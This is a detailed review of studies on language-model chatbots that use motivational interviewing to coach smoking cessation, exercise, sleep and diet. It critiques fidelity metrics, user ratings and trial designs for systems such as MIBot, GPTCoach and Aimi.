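- The off-track classifier looked for people who were deliberately derailing the conversation, so that the team could remove them from the data. It gave them the benefit of the doubt.
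- The end classifier detected when either side wanted to stop. The chatbot then summarised the conversation and asked whether the person wished to continue.

GPT-4o did not follow all of its instructions. The prompt bans openings such as "It sounds like", but the chatbot uses those words in Ali and colleagues' sample conversation. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not talk more than your client." *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot* (Mahmood, 2025), a master's thesis on the same project, reports averages of 58 utterances of about 15 words for MIBot and 23 utterances of 7 words for the smoker. MIBot therefore used roughly 850 words to the smoker's 160, or about five times as many.

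### What 106 smokers reported

Ali and colleagues recruited smokers in November 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants smoked at least five cigarettes a day and received £6.50 for one conversation and a survey a week later. Of 159 people screened, the team kept the 106 suitable for MI. Of these, 103 had rated their confidence at 5 or below. The other three were more confident but thought quitting much less important.

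| Readiness ruler (0–10) | Before | Just after | One week later | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 (p < 0.001) |
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 (p < 0.005) |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (p = 0.22) |

Confidence rose in about 60% of participants and fell in about 14% according to the paper, or 20% according to one passage of the thesis. For comparison, Ali and colleagues cite a study in which human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points in five sessions over ten weeks.

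MIBot's average CARE score was 42 out of 50, and 11% of participants gave it full marks. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, with full marks from 48% of patients. MIBot did best on being positive (4.6 out of 5) and on letting people tell their story (4.5). It did worst on helping them take control (3.8) and on making a plan with them (3.6), even though the prompt gave detailed instructions on when and how to start planning. Some of these low marks may be due to how answers were scored. Ali and colleagues describe each item as running from 0 to 5, which suggests that "does not apply" counted as zero.

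The MIBot team also reports that 92% of participants enjoyed the session and 66% found it helpful. The team did not ask about either directly, but inferred both figures from three open questions, which asked for three words to describe the chatbot, what the person would change, and whether the conversation had helped them realise anything about their smoking. "Understanding" was the most common positive word and "repetitive" the most common negative one. Mahmood says that the 31% of participants who liked MIBot but did not find it helpful often wanted more direct advice or concrete tools. The chatbot's fidelity to MI may therefore have made this group less likely to find it helpful.

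For fidelity, the team used AutoMISC, another set of GPT-4o prompts, which agreed fairly well with human coders. They also ran it on public demonstrations of good and bad counselling:

| AutoMISC average | Poor human sessions | Good human sessions | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent utterances | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflections per question | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Change talk, as a share of change and sustain talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

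The 98% is a good result, but it shows only that MIBot hardly ever confronted people, warned them or gave unrequested advice. MIBot also did most of the talking, which doesn't lower this score. Ali and colleagues counted every question as MI-consistent, although only open questions qualify under the MISC. They argue that MIBot seldom asked closed questions, but in their sample conversation about eight of some twenty could be answered yes or no. Correcting for this would barely change the percentage, because the MISC total excludes closed questions. The ratio of 1.3 reflections per question is a weaker result, between the MITI's "fair" and "good" thresholds and well below the ratio in the good human sessions.

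### How much would confidence have risen anyway?

The study had no control group, so some of the 1.7-point rise may have nothing to do with MIBot. Regression to the mean probably contributed. People's answers to a question like "how confident are you?" vary from day to day, so a study that admits only people with low scores will include some who are having an unusually bad day. Those people will tend to score higher a week later, even without a chatbot.

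A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be:

expected rise = (1 − r) × (average of everyone screened − average of those selected)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings a week apart if nothing is done in the meantime. The selected group's average is known (2.8), but the rest requires assumptions:

- **Assumption 1:** the 53 people screened out had an average confidence of 7.5. The rules imply that they all scored above 5. The average for all 159 is then (106 × 2.8 + 53 × 7.5) / 159, or about 4.4, which is 1.6 above the selected group.
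- **Assumption 2:** r is between 0.5 and 0.8.
- **Assumption 3:** without the chatbot, the average and spread for all 159 would have stayed the same, and the relation between the two ratings is a straight line.

| Assumed r | Rise expected from regression alone | Left over from 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Moving the assumed 7.5 up or down by a point changes these results by less than 0.2. Mahmood's breakdown by starting confidence suggests a rough value for r. People who started at 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 averaged 2.7, 4.2 and 5.8 a week later, so each extra point at the start went with about 0.8 of a point more at the end. If MIBot helped everyone equally, this favours the top row. On these assumptions, regression to the mean explains only part of the rise, perhaps a fifth.

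Regression to the mean could equally explain why the least confident smokers gained the most confidence (2.2 points), which weakens Mahmood's inference that MIBot is most beneficial for them. Mahmood attributes the average fall of 1.7 points among the three smokers who started with high confidence to regression to the mean, but the same effect also pushes low scores up.

The remaining rise can't all be attributed to MIBot either. Participants knew what the researchers hoped for and were paid by them, which may have raised their answers. Just spending 20 minutes thinking about smoking may also help. The closest thing to a comparison group is the 52 people in 2022 who answered five questions and got "Thank you" each time. The team selected them by much the same rule and also paid them, and their confidence rose by 1.0. Brown and colleagues also cite an experiment in which smokers' motivation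 rose whether or not a scripted chatbot used MI.

This leaves a difference of about 0.7 of a point for what GPT-4o added to the five bare questions. A standard test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 for that difference, and the two groups were recruited two years apart, so the gain from the generated conversation could well be zero. Mahmood's own comparison with version 5.2 found no significant difference in confidence (p = 0.165) but a large difference in perceived empathy.

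### Did anyone try to quit?

Ali and colleagues asked participants about quit attempts but don't report the results in their paper. Mahmood's thesis reports that 34 of the 106 participants had tried to quit in the week before the conversation, and 37 had in the week after. A quit attempt meant deliberately going more than 24 hours without smoking.

Mahmood highlights 15 people who tried after the conversation but not before, and says that this 14% is in line with the results of brief counselling. But 12 people went the other way, having tried before the conversation and not after it. If MIBot had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would happen by chance about 70% of the time. Earlier versions did no better:

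| MIBot version | What it did | Confidence after a week | CARE | Tried to quit, week before → week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | Five questions, "Thank you" | +1.0 | 31.5 | not asked → 35% |
| 5.0 | Added GPT-2 reflections | +1.2 | 33.1 | 39% → 34% |
| 5.1 | Better reflections | +1.3 | 35.3 | 26% → 25% |
| 5.2 | Longer conversation | +1.3 | 36.2 | 40% → 38% |
| 6.3A | GPT-4o wrote everything | +1.7 | 42 | 32% → 35% |

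Over two years, users came to find MIBot much more empathic, while the number trying to quit hardly changed. A week is a short time to see a change, and Brown and colleagues warn that participants understood "quit attempt" in different ways. Still, the team chose to measure confidence because it is supposed to predict quitting, and so far confidence has risen without a clear rise in attempts.

### Trials that could settle it

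Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of one MIBot session against a simpler digital intervention. No such trial seems to have been registered or reported since.

Other recent studies of generative chatbots are small and mostly about feasibility. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) added a ChatGPT-based bot to a text-message programme and followed 23 smokers for four weeks. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) was also a feasibility study. Neither was designed to show whether a chatbot makes people more likely to stop smoking.

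QuitBot is further along, though it is only partly generative. It draws answers from a library of 11,000 prepared question-and-answer pairs and uses a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for questions the library doesn't cover. Its developers described a randomised trial in *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (2024), then published the protocol for a full-scale trial in *Efficacy of a conversational chatbot for cigarette smoking cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues). In May 2026, Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, still listed only the protocol as a publication for the full trial.

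Some studies report abstinence, but none isolates the effect of a generative coach. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, a study from Tilburg University, 18.6% of participants stayed off cigarettes throughout and 37.3% had not smoked in the past seven days. The study had no control group, and its ethics approval has a 2021 number, so the chatbot probably predates current language models. Users liked the chatbot less over time, which the researchers attribute to fading novelty, but this did not affect the outcomes.

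*Effect of mobile interventions with nicotine replacement therapy sampling* summarises an older randomised trial in primary care, where a chatbot raised the odds of biochemically confirmed abstinence at six months by about half compared with usual care. The confidence interval ran from no effect to more than double the odds. In another older randomised trial, adding a chatbot to a quitting app doubled people's use of the app, but only 10.7% answered the survey after a month, too few to tell whether more of them had quit.

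The strongest abstinence result comes from a trial that combined live counselling with a chatbot. It randomised 590 people, tested their breath or saliva after six months and kept track of 98% of them, according to the quitline association NAQC. For three months, half could message a live counsellor and a chatbot, while the other half received eight generic text messages. Both groups also had the usual treatment. Pharmacy Daily reports that 46% of the first group were not smoking at six months, against 36% of the second. The trial had no group with the chatbot alone, so the counsellor may account for most of the difference.

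A pilot at the University of California, Irvine will come closer to isolating the software's effect. Tundra Space's *Chatbot for Online Support Groups to Treat Tobacco Addiction* describes a plan to put a language model into small online support groups for people quitting smoking. The model will reply only when no human member does. The control groups will get a bot that posts the same daily discussion topics but can't respond. Syfrah lists a target of 120 participants and a start date of December 2026.

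## How did physical-activity coaches score with experts and with users?

In two studies of physical-activity coaches, human experts coded the same conversations that users had rated. This allows a more direct comparison than with MIBot, where users rated empathy but software scored fidelity. Studies with human coding are rare. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies published by April 2026 and lists only one in which human experts coded the coach's MI, that of Stanford University's GPTCoach. A larger study in the review, with 140 participants, used GPT-4o to code the MI. The second study with human coding, of a coach called Aimi, appeared in July 2026, too late for the review.

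### How GPTCoach produces a reply

For *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 health professionals, including health coaches and personal trainers, and 10 people who might want coaching. The professionals said they avoid handing out solutions, and several named MI as their guide. One described the coach as sitting in the passenger seat. The team wanted a chatbot that would hold back in the same way, but with ordinary prompts GPT-4 strayed from the planned conversation and kept giving unsolicited advice.

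The planned conversation was the first session of Active Choices, a Stanford counselling programme with good evidence behind it. The coach introduces the programme, asks about past exercise, barriers and motivation, helps the client set a goal, and then discusses what might get in the way. To keep GPT-4 to this plan, the team used prompt chains, in which the model completes intermediate steps before the user sees a reply. GPTCoach has three:

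- The dialogue-state chain controls the topic. After each message from the user, GPT-4 judges whether the current task, such as asking about injuries, is complete. If it is, the system loads the instructions for the next topic.
- The motivational-interviewing chain controls the style. GPT-4 picks one of 11 strategies adapted from the MISC, such as "reflect", "affirm" or "advise with permission", and then writes a reply that follows it.
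- The tool-use chain brings in data from the user's phone or watch. If the reply doesn't already draw on the data, GPT-4 judges whether it should, and the system can add a chart of, say, last month's steps.

The model's reply could include more than the chosen strategy called for. In one case the model picked "question", but it told the user that many people find it hard to stay motivated before asking about injuries.

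### What users thought of GPTCoach

Sixteen adults each had one conversation with GPTCoach during a one-hour appointment, in person or on Zoom. They thought aloud while a researcher watched, then rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement about GPTCoach | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I felt supported | 4.8 |
| I felt comfortable sharing my concerns | 4.8 |
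| The advice was personalised | 4.6 |
| The chatbot was empathetic | 4.5 |
| It made me more motivated to change | 4.0 |
| It gave me new insights about my activity | 3.7 |
| The advice was generic | 2.5 |
| It gave me unsolicited advice | 1.8 |

Some participants preferred the chatbot to people they had dealt with. One had stopped seeing a doctor whose demands about exercise felt threatening, and said the chatbot did not feel threatening at all. Another liked that it had no gender or body shape that they could compare themselves with.

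Participants complained mostly about the questions and vague advice. One found the questions "rapid fire" and a little overwhelming, partly because GPT-4 sometimes put several in one message. Some wanted more specific advice at the end, after telling the chatbot so much about themselves. The chatbot did not always specify which days to exercise or what to do in each session, and several people had to ask. Older and less active participants were often happy with general advice. One person wanted a taskmaster, but admitted that someone who has just missed a workout would want kindness.

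The conditions favoured high ratings. A researcher was present throughout, the team had recruited some participants through personal connections, and all but one participant said they wanted to become more active. No one rated a second coach for comparison. MI may have contributed to the 4.5 for empathy, but participants might have given the same score to any patient, polite chatbot that remembered details such as a bad shoulder.

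### What the coders counted

For the expert scores, Jörke and colleagues hired six trained MITI coders from an agency that also evaluates human therapists. Three of them coded each conversation independently. Their agreement on the totals was high on average (an intraclass correlation of 0.79), but they also met to recode passages where they had disagreed substantially, which may have raised that figure.

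The published totals are sums of three codings of each of the 16 conversations, so dividing a total by 48 gives the average per conversation. Each code counts at most once per message.

| MITI code | Total | Share of codes | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 684 | 32.9% | 14.3 |
| Giving information | 645 | 31.1% | 13.4 |
| Affirmation | 283 | 13.6% | 5.9 |
| Persuading without permission | 140 | 6.7% | 2.9 |
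| Seeking collaboration | 136 | 6.6% | 2.8 |
| Persuading with permission | 95 | 4.6% | 2.0 |
| Simple reflection | 44 | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Complex reflection | 43 | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Emphasising autonomy | 6 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Confronting | 0 | 0% | 0 |

GPTCoach made 87 reflections and asked 684 questions, a ratio of 0.13. The MITI's threshold for "fair" is a ratio of 1. About half of the reflections were complex, which would normally be a respectable share, but a typical conversation had fewer than two reflections of any kind.

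One experienced coder said that the scores resembled those of human counsellors in training, who have the building blocks of MI but have not mastered it. The coders liked the respectful tone and the attention to clients' strengths. But when a user spoke in favour of changing, GPTCoach tended to respond with encouragement or advice, whereas a skilled counsellor would have drawn out more of the user's own reasons. It also wrote too much, with messages two to three times as long as the users', and the gap grew as the conversation went on.

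GPTCoach probably scored low in large part because of its instructions. For most topics they are lists of things to ask, and in the MI chain GPT-4 chose "question" for 65.7% of its replies. When the conversation reaches obstacles, the instructions supply ready-made answers to ten common ones. If the user cites lack of time, for example, the model is told to point out that "inactive people have as much free time as those who exercise". Volunteering this is persuasion, which fits the coders' finding that unsolicited persuasion came mostly late in the conversation. A human who followed the instructions closely would also ask a lot of questions.

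Users and coders disagreed most clearly about unsolicited advice. The coders found nearly three messages per conversation that persuaded without permission, while users mostly denied that the chatbot had given unsolicited advice (1.8 out of 5). Both could be right, because they may have applied different standards. People who come for an exercise plan may feel they have already asked for advice, but a MITI coder looks for permission in the conversation itself. The persuasion code also covers arguments and opinions, which users might not think of as advice.

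Jörke and colleagues report the coders' counts but no MITI global ratings, so there is no expert empathy score to compare with the users' 4.5. The nearest evidence is the shortage of reflections, the main way a counsellor shows understanding in MI. Users evidently felt understood despite that shortage. For instance, they mentioned that the chatbot acknowledged an old injury, which requires only retaining what the user typed.

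### Where the 93% comes from

Jörke and colleagues' headline result is that 93% of GPTCoach's codes were "MI-consistent or neutral". The last two words matter, because nearly a third of all codes were for giving information, which is neutral. The result depends on what one does with these:

| Treatment of neutral information | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as acceptable | (1,291 + 645) / 2,076 | 93.3% |
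| Drops out of the total | 1,291 / (1,291 + 140) | 90.2% |
| Stays in the total and earns nothing | 1,291 / 2,076 | 62.2% |

Only 62% of the 1,291 codes were strictly consistent with motivational interviewing (MI), and that figure is generous because it includes every question. Questions make up more than half of the codes, and only the open ones would count as consistent under the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC).

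Later papers have not always kept the qualification. Shenoi and colleagues, who built Aimi, cite GPTCoach as having 93.3% "MI-consistent utterances" and compare this with their own coach's 100%. The 100% comes from the MISC formula, which leaves out neutral utterances, so the more comparable figure for GPTCoach is 90%. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching*, also list GPTCoach as "MI-consistent 93%". They gave the GPTCoach study five out of five for rigour, while the median among their 20 studies was 2.5. Their scale gives points for things like validated instruments and a comparison group but not for sample size, so a study of 16 people can get full marks.

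Other authors have been more careful. Silacci and colleagues write "MI-consistent/neutral". Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in effect do the same in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey whose authors include GPTCoach's lead developer.

### A blind comparison with plain GPT-4

Jörke and colleagues also tested whether the prompt chains made a difference. They took the opening of each participant's real conversation, up to where GPTCoach asks if there are any questions or concerns, and made ten versions, each ending with an invented answer about a different barrier to exercise, such as tiredness or an unsafe neighbourhood. GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 each wrote the next reply in all 160 conversations. Plain GPT-4 had the same general instructions to be a warm, evidence-based health coach but none of the chains. The most experienced coder then coded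 all 320 replies without knowing which system had written them.

| | Plain GPT-4 | GPTCoach |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that persuade without permission | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Replies that persuade with permission | 35.0% | 0.6% |
| Replies that ask a question | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| Codes strictly consistent with MI | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| Codes inconsistent with MI | 17.1% | 3.5% |

GPTCoach used much less unsolicited persuasion than plain GPT-4. When an invented user said it was too cold and dark to exercise, plain GPT-4 suggested yoga, pilates, weight training and dancing at home. GPTCoach sympathised about the weather and asked what kinds of activity the person had done before.

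This comparison also shows that the "consistent or neutral" measure is lenient. Plain GPT-4 would score 83% on it, even though it gave unrequested advice in more than two-fifths of its replies.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the gap. First, GPTCoach is instructed to ask about past exercise at this point in the programme, and it does so in all five examples that Jörke and colleagues print, whatever the user has just said. When one invented user said they were ashamed of never having exercised, GPTCoach called this normal, said that everyone is there for their own health, and asked what activity the person had tried. This reply avoids persuasion, but a good MI counsellor would probably have spent a moment on the shame before asking. Second, the test stops before the later stages, where GPTCoach did more persuading. In the full conversations, 6.7% of its codes were inconsistent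 with MI, about twice the share in this test, and the share was higher still when a machine recoded the same transcripts with the MISC.

Plain GPT-4 was also a weak baseline. Its instructions didn't mention MI or tell it to hold back ordinary advice, so a single longer prompt might have closed much of the gap without any prompt chains. Both systems ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The experts' preference for GPTCoach is fairly well supported, but nobody asked users to rate the plain version, so we don't know if they would have shared that preference. Some might have liked the list of indoor exercises. The team later put the coach into a phone app and tested it in a field study, described in *Bloom* (2025).

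### How Aimi moves through a session

Shenoi and colleagues did include a comparison for users. Their coach, Aimi, runs on Llama 3.3 70B. Like GPTCoach, it splits each reply into several steps, but it follows the four processes of MI instead of an exercise programme.

Aimi works from a written specification of what behaviour to work on, with whom and under what guidelines. Every session begins in the engaging stage. When a message arrives, one prompt has Llama check whether the conversation has met the current stage's goals, and if it has, the system moves to the next stage. Alongside it, a second prompt detects off-topic messages, such as complaints about work in a session on exercise, so that the coach can acknowledge them and return to the topic. A third returns the conversation from planning to evoking when a user doubts the goal.

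Llama then receives a list of MI techniques suited to the stage and drafts a plan for the reply. A final prompt turns the plan into the message the user sees. The whole process took a median of 4.8 seconds.

The team compared Aimi with two other text-based coaches. One was a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course in MI and a two-day refresher with expert trainers. The other was a scripted chatbot inspired by MI, whose users clicked ready-made answers. Eighteen adults in Singapore talked to all three for about 20 minutes each, without being told which was which. An expert MI trainer coded the transcripts.

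| Expert's scores (medians) | Aimi | Novice human | Scripted bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Open questions, share of all questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| MI-consistent utterances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change talk by the client | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Empathy (1–7) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| MI spirit (1–7) | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
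| Overall coach rating (1–7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Aimi had the highest median on most of the counts, but its lead over the human was statistically significant only for open questions and change talk. The two were level on the expert's global ratings. Both received an overall rating of 4, which is where MISC coders start before they adjust up or down, so the expert judged both to be about average.

The percentage of MI-consistent utterances is weak evidence of MI skill by itself, as with MIBot's 98%. The scripted bot had a median of 100%, the same as the other two, although it typically made no complex reflections and asked four questions for every reflection.

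The lead in change talk looks more impressive because MI aims to draw out change talk, but the participants were acting. The team told them to play a physically inactive person, and 12 of the 18 already met the guideline of 150 minutes of activity a week. An active person pretending to be inactive has no real ambivalence to overcome and may agree to exercise rather easily. Users of the scripted bot could only pick from answers that its developers had written, so its 67% partly reflects the script.

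### What Aimi's users preferred

| Users' ratings (medians) | Aimi | Novice human | Scripted bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the coach (1–6) | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Motivation to change (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Linguistic quality (1–5) | 3.58 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Usability (1–5) | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

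None of these measures differed significantly across the three coaches. In the pairwise tests, users reported a better alliance with the human than with the scripted bot (p = 0.04), but the overall test for alliance was not significant (p = 0.11), so this is weak evidence.

Users may not have liked all three coaches equally. Eighteen people are too few to detect anything but large differences, and the scripted bot had the lowest median on five of the seven measures. On empathy, the expert and the users put the coaches in the same order, with Aimi and the human level and the bot behind. Aimi led the human on the expert's counts, but the users' ratings showed no clear preference for Aimi over the human.

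In written comments, participants liked that Aimi responded to what they typed and could return to the point after a digression. One called it by far the most intuitive of the three and felt motivated to exercise afterwards. The most common complaint was about its reflections and summaries. "The coach repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me," wrote one man, who found it annoying after a while. Another participant understood that the repetition was meant to make her feel heard but thought the replies were too long and redundant.

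Users also complained that Aimi would not make suggestions. One woman said it asked too many questions, and when she asked for a suggestion, it phrased the suggestion as a question. One man objected to being asked how walking might help his health problems, because he thought it was the coach's job to tell him.

Shenoi and colleagues interpret this as a "fidelity-engagement" paradox, in which the techniques that experts rate highly annoy users. The idea has some merit, especially since the MI experts who tried Steenstra and colleagues' alcohol counsellor made a similar complaint about reflections. But Aimi is weak evidence for it. Aimi made fewer than one reflection per question, which is below the MITI's threshold for "fair", so it is hard to argue that the problem was too much fidelity. The problem may have been clumsy reflections, since a reflection that mostly repeats the user's sentence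 at length is both poor MI and irritating.

MI also allows a coach to give advice when a user asks for it, since asking counts as permission. Aimi's workflow may have made this harder because it supplies techniques by stage, so a user who wants practical help before the planning stage may get another question instead. The man who thought the coach should do the instructing is harder to accommodate, since he objected to a basic part of MI.

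Participants wanted more concrete guidance from the other coaches too. One said the human coach's answers were "merely words of encouragement", and others said the scripted bot gave them facts and tips but no plan. So this complaint wasn't specific to Aimi or to language models.

### How far to trust the comparison with a human

The human coach's slow replies were a serious handicap. The median reply took 38 seconds, against about 5 for Aimi, and a quarter took more than 75. Participants said they lost interest while waiting. A practised coach who typed faster might well have earned better ratings, but Shenoi and colleagues deliberately chose a novice because experts are too scarce to staff a large programme. That comparison makes sense for deciding what to deploy, but it can't show how Aimi compares with skilled MI. The delays also made it easy to guess which coach was human, and the clickable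 answers revealed which was the scripted bot.

Some of the differences between coaches could also be effects of session order. Each participant met all three coaches in one 90-minute visit, playing an inactive person every time, and by the third session had probably rehearsed their lines and grown tired of them. Researchers usually counterbalance the order so that each coach comes first, second and third equally often. Here the order depended partly on when the human coach was free, and the team did not fully balance it.

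Only one expert coded Aimi's transcripts, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. This is particularly worrying for the distinction between simple and complex reflections, where Aimi appeared to do well, because telling them apart takes judgement. GPTCoach's coding was much stronger because three people coded each conversation.

The claims about Aimi became more modest between submission and publication. The abstract that Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) submitted in February 2026 for *An LLM-based Motivational Interviewing Conversational Agent for Health Behaviour Change* reported "higher fidelity scores than the trained human coach" and a randomised order, although its conclusion already called Aimi's fidelity comparable to that of trained coaches. The published abstract calls the scores "comparable to" those of a coach now described as a novice, and the methods section explains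 that true randomisation was not feasible. The later wording fits the data better, but "comparable" here means that 18 role-played sessions per coach revealed no difference on most measures, and a study that small could easily have missed one.

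## What has been tested in diet and sleep coaching?

The evidence on diet and sleep coaching is thinner than on physical activity. Two groups had experts code activity coaches' conversations, but none of the nine diet or sleep projects described here appears to have done the same with the MITI or the MISC. The six fidelity checks that Karve and colleagues found concerned smoking (four), alcohol (one), and opioid use in pregnancy (one). The Chinese fine-tuning study comes closest, as researchers played clients with goals that included losing weight and sleeping better, but its MITI scores, quoted earlier, combine all the goals.

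### Sleep: answers, exams and wearables

Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing health coaching*, compared single replies from a language model with those from human health coaches. They took 100 questions about sleep that clients had asked during a pilot trial, along with the coaches' replies. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that could look up reference material, answered the same questions. Experts, lay users and GPT-4 rated 90 of the pairs of replies from 1 to 5 for accuracy, readability, helpfulness, empathy and likelihood of harm, and chose the better reply in each pair.

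The experts' and GPT-4's ratings showed no difference between the model and the coaches on any of the five criteria, but lay users rated the model's replies as more helpful. In 249 head-to-head choices, a third of them made by GPT-4, raters preferred the model's reply 62% of the time, and all three groups of raters favoured it. Longer replies scored higher for accuracy and empathy but lower for readability, so length may explain part of the model's success if it wrote more than the coaches did. The raters judged empathy from a single written reply, not from a whole conversation as a MITI coder would.

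Google's sleep and fitness model is further still from counselling. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024) says the team started from Gemini Ultra 1.0 because it was the most accurate on professional exam questions, then tested it on written case studies. For sleep, the model had to draw insights from a person's data, suggest causes and make recommendations. Its earlier answers fed into the later parts, so an early mistake could carry through, as it can in a real session. But a case study has no client who can reply, so the model had nobody whose words it could reflect back or whose permission it could ask. The next section covers Google's work on five coaching agents, which includes sleep scenarios and is more relevant to coaching style.

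In *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education*, experienced raters scored the sleep recommendations that GPT-4o and Google Gemini wrote for athletes. GPT-4o with the most detailed prompt did best, but only 8 of its 13 ratings were above the neutral mark of 3. The recommendations largely left out family commitments, which a coach using MI would normally hear about from the athlete.

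Two projects have tested sleep coaching in people's daily lives. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) describes one of them, HealthGuru, a chatbot that 16 people used in an eight-week comparison with a simpler chatbot. HealthGuru combines data from wearable devices with a bandit algorithm, which tries out options and learns which ones suit the user. The algorithm picks a sleep-enhancing activity for the chatbot to suggest. How a MITI coder would rate that suggestion depends partly on whether the chatbot asked permission first.

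In a four-week pilot trial by Liu, Ito and colleagues, university students got coaching from peers and information from a question-answering system. This division makes some sense given how differently experts grade counselling and factual information.

There is little evidence yet that AI coaching improves sleep. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* reports no significant improvement in sleep quality or sleep scores from AI coaching, but cites only one study for this. Human coaching generally did better.

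### Why good advice can be poor MI

Suppose a client says, "I know I should go to bed earlier, but the evening is the only time I get to myself." Here are four possible replies, with the likely view of someone checking the advice and of a MITI coder:

| Reply | Advice grader | MITI coder |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep a fixed bedtime and put your phone away an hour before." | Accurate and practical | Persuasion without permission |
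| "Most adults need at least seven hours." | Accurate | Neutral information |
| "Those hours are the only ones that belong to you." | No advice to grade | Complex reflection |
| "Would you like to hear what has helped other people?" | No advice to grade | Seeking collaboration |

The first reply would score highest in most of the sleep studies above and lowest on the MITI. A model that has learned to give full, correct answers will therefore tend to score lower on MI, and one that follows MI closely may seem unhelpful to someone checking its advice.

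The conflict depends on who raises the subject. If the client had asked how to fall asleep sooner, the first reply would have been consistent with MI, because asking counts as permission. Ong and colleagues rated only exchanges that began with a client's question, but a client who is ambivalent about going to bed earlier may never ask one. Their results are compatible with good MI, but they can't show whether the model would have held back advice that nobody had asked for.

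Advice also has to fit the client's readiness to change, and a check for accuracy can miss whether it does. A study reported in Neuroscience News' *Bridging Motivation Gaps* used 25 scenarios covering five health topics and five stages of readiness. The researchers judged whether replies from ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 were relevant and complete for the client's stage, and found a major gap at certain stages. These models are old, and completeness may not be a good measure in MI, where a coach often does better to say one thing and wait.

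In longer conversations, a model can shift from counselling to giving advice. The trade magazine mivision reported in September 2025 on a test led by Candice Oster at Flinders University in Australia, apparently the study with actors that Jha and colleagues cite. ChatGPT-4 attempted MI but eventually moved on to lengthy bouts of "telling". A grader who checked only the accuracy of the information might have missed this problem.

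### Diet: one trial of advice and one of MI

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) describe their study in *When LLMs Can't Help* as the first randomised trial of language models in nutrition. For seven weeks, 81 people logged their meals in a calorie-counting app and talked to a chatbot on Telegram. One group had a rule-based chatbot that summarised their food diaries. A second group had the same chatbot, but Llama 3 8B reworded its messages. The third group also had a counselling feature, which used Llama 3 fine-tuned on about 100,000 expert-checked supportive replies.

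The team did not present the counselling as MI, but it shares some of MI's elements. When a user described a problem, the chatbot offered a reflection and asked if it was right. It then offered comfort and a more positive view of the problem, and asked permission before making a suggestion. The execution was rather mechanical. When a user said "I eat more because of stress", the chatbot asked whether they were saying that they ate more when stressed. A MITI coder could well count that as a question, and as a reflection it adds nothing to what the user said.

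Before the trial, the team had 20 crowd workers compare the reworded messages with the originals. They preferred the new wording about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. These preferences did not carry over into clear benefits:

| Change from week 1 to week 7 | Rules only | With rewording | With rewording and counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to calorie goal (percentage points) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
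| Closer to carbohydrate goal | 2.5 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| Closer to sugar goal | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| Positive mood score | −0.1 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Messages sent per week | 23 → 10 | 24 → 10 | 28 → 13 |

Li and colleagues compared the three groups in pairs on six dietary measures, which makes 18 tests. The only significant difference was that the counselling group improved more on carbohydrates than the rewording group (p = 0.02), and about one significant result in 18 would be expected by chance. Mood did not differ significantly between the groups. The counselling group used the chatbot on more days than the rules-only group, but the chatbot also prompted them every Friday to try the counselling.

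Some users liked the supportive tone, while others found the advice generic or thought the comforting got in the way of a useful answer. One objected to being told that snacking can "fuel your body", which could encourage the habit they wanted to break. Many wanted meal recommendations, which the team had left out for safety reasons.

The trial is better evidence against this chatbot than against diet coaching by language models in general. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, the counselling did not draw on the user's food diary, and each group had fewer than 30 people. Nobody coded the conversations for MI, so we can't tell from the result whether faithful MI would have worked better.

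*You tell me* (Meyer and Elsweiler, 2024) reports a German experiment that tested MI directly by randomly assigning people to plain GPT-4 or a version adapted for MI. Participants chose to talk about healthier eating, procrastination or living more sustainably, and about 30% of the chats were about eating. In the MI version, software classified each message as change talk or sustain talk, picked a suitable technique and prompted GPT-4 to use it without giving active tips. Both versions followed a script at the beginning and end, and GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's five turns in between.

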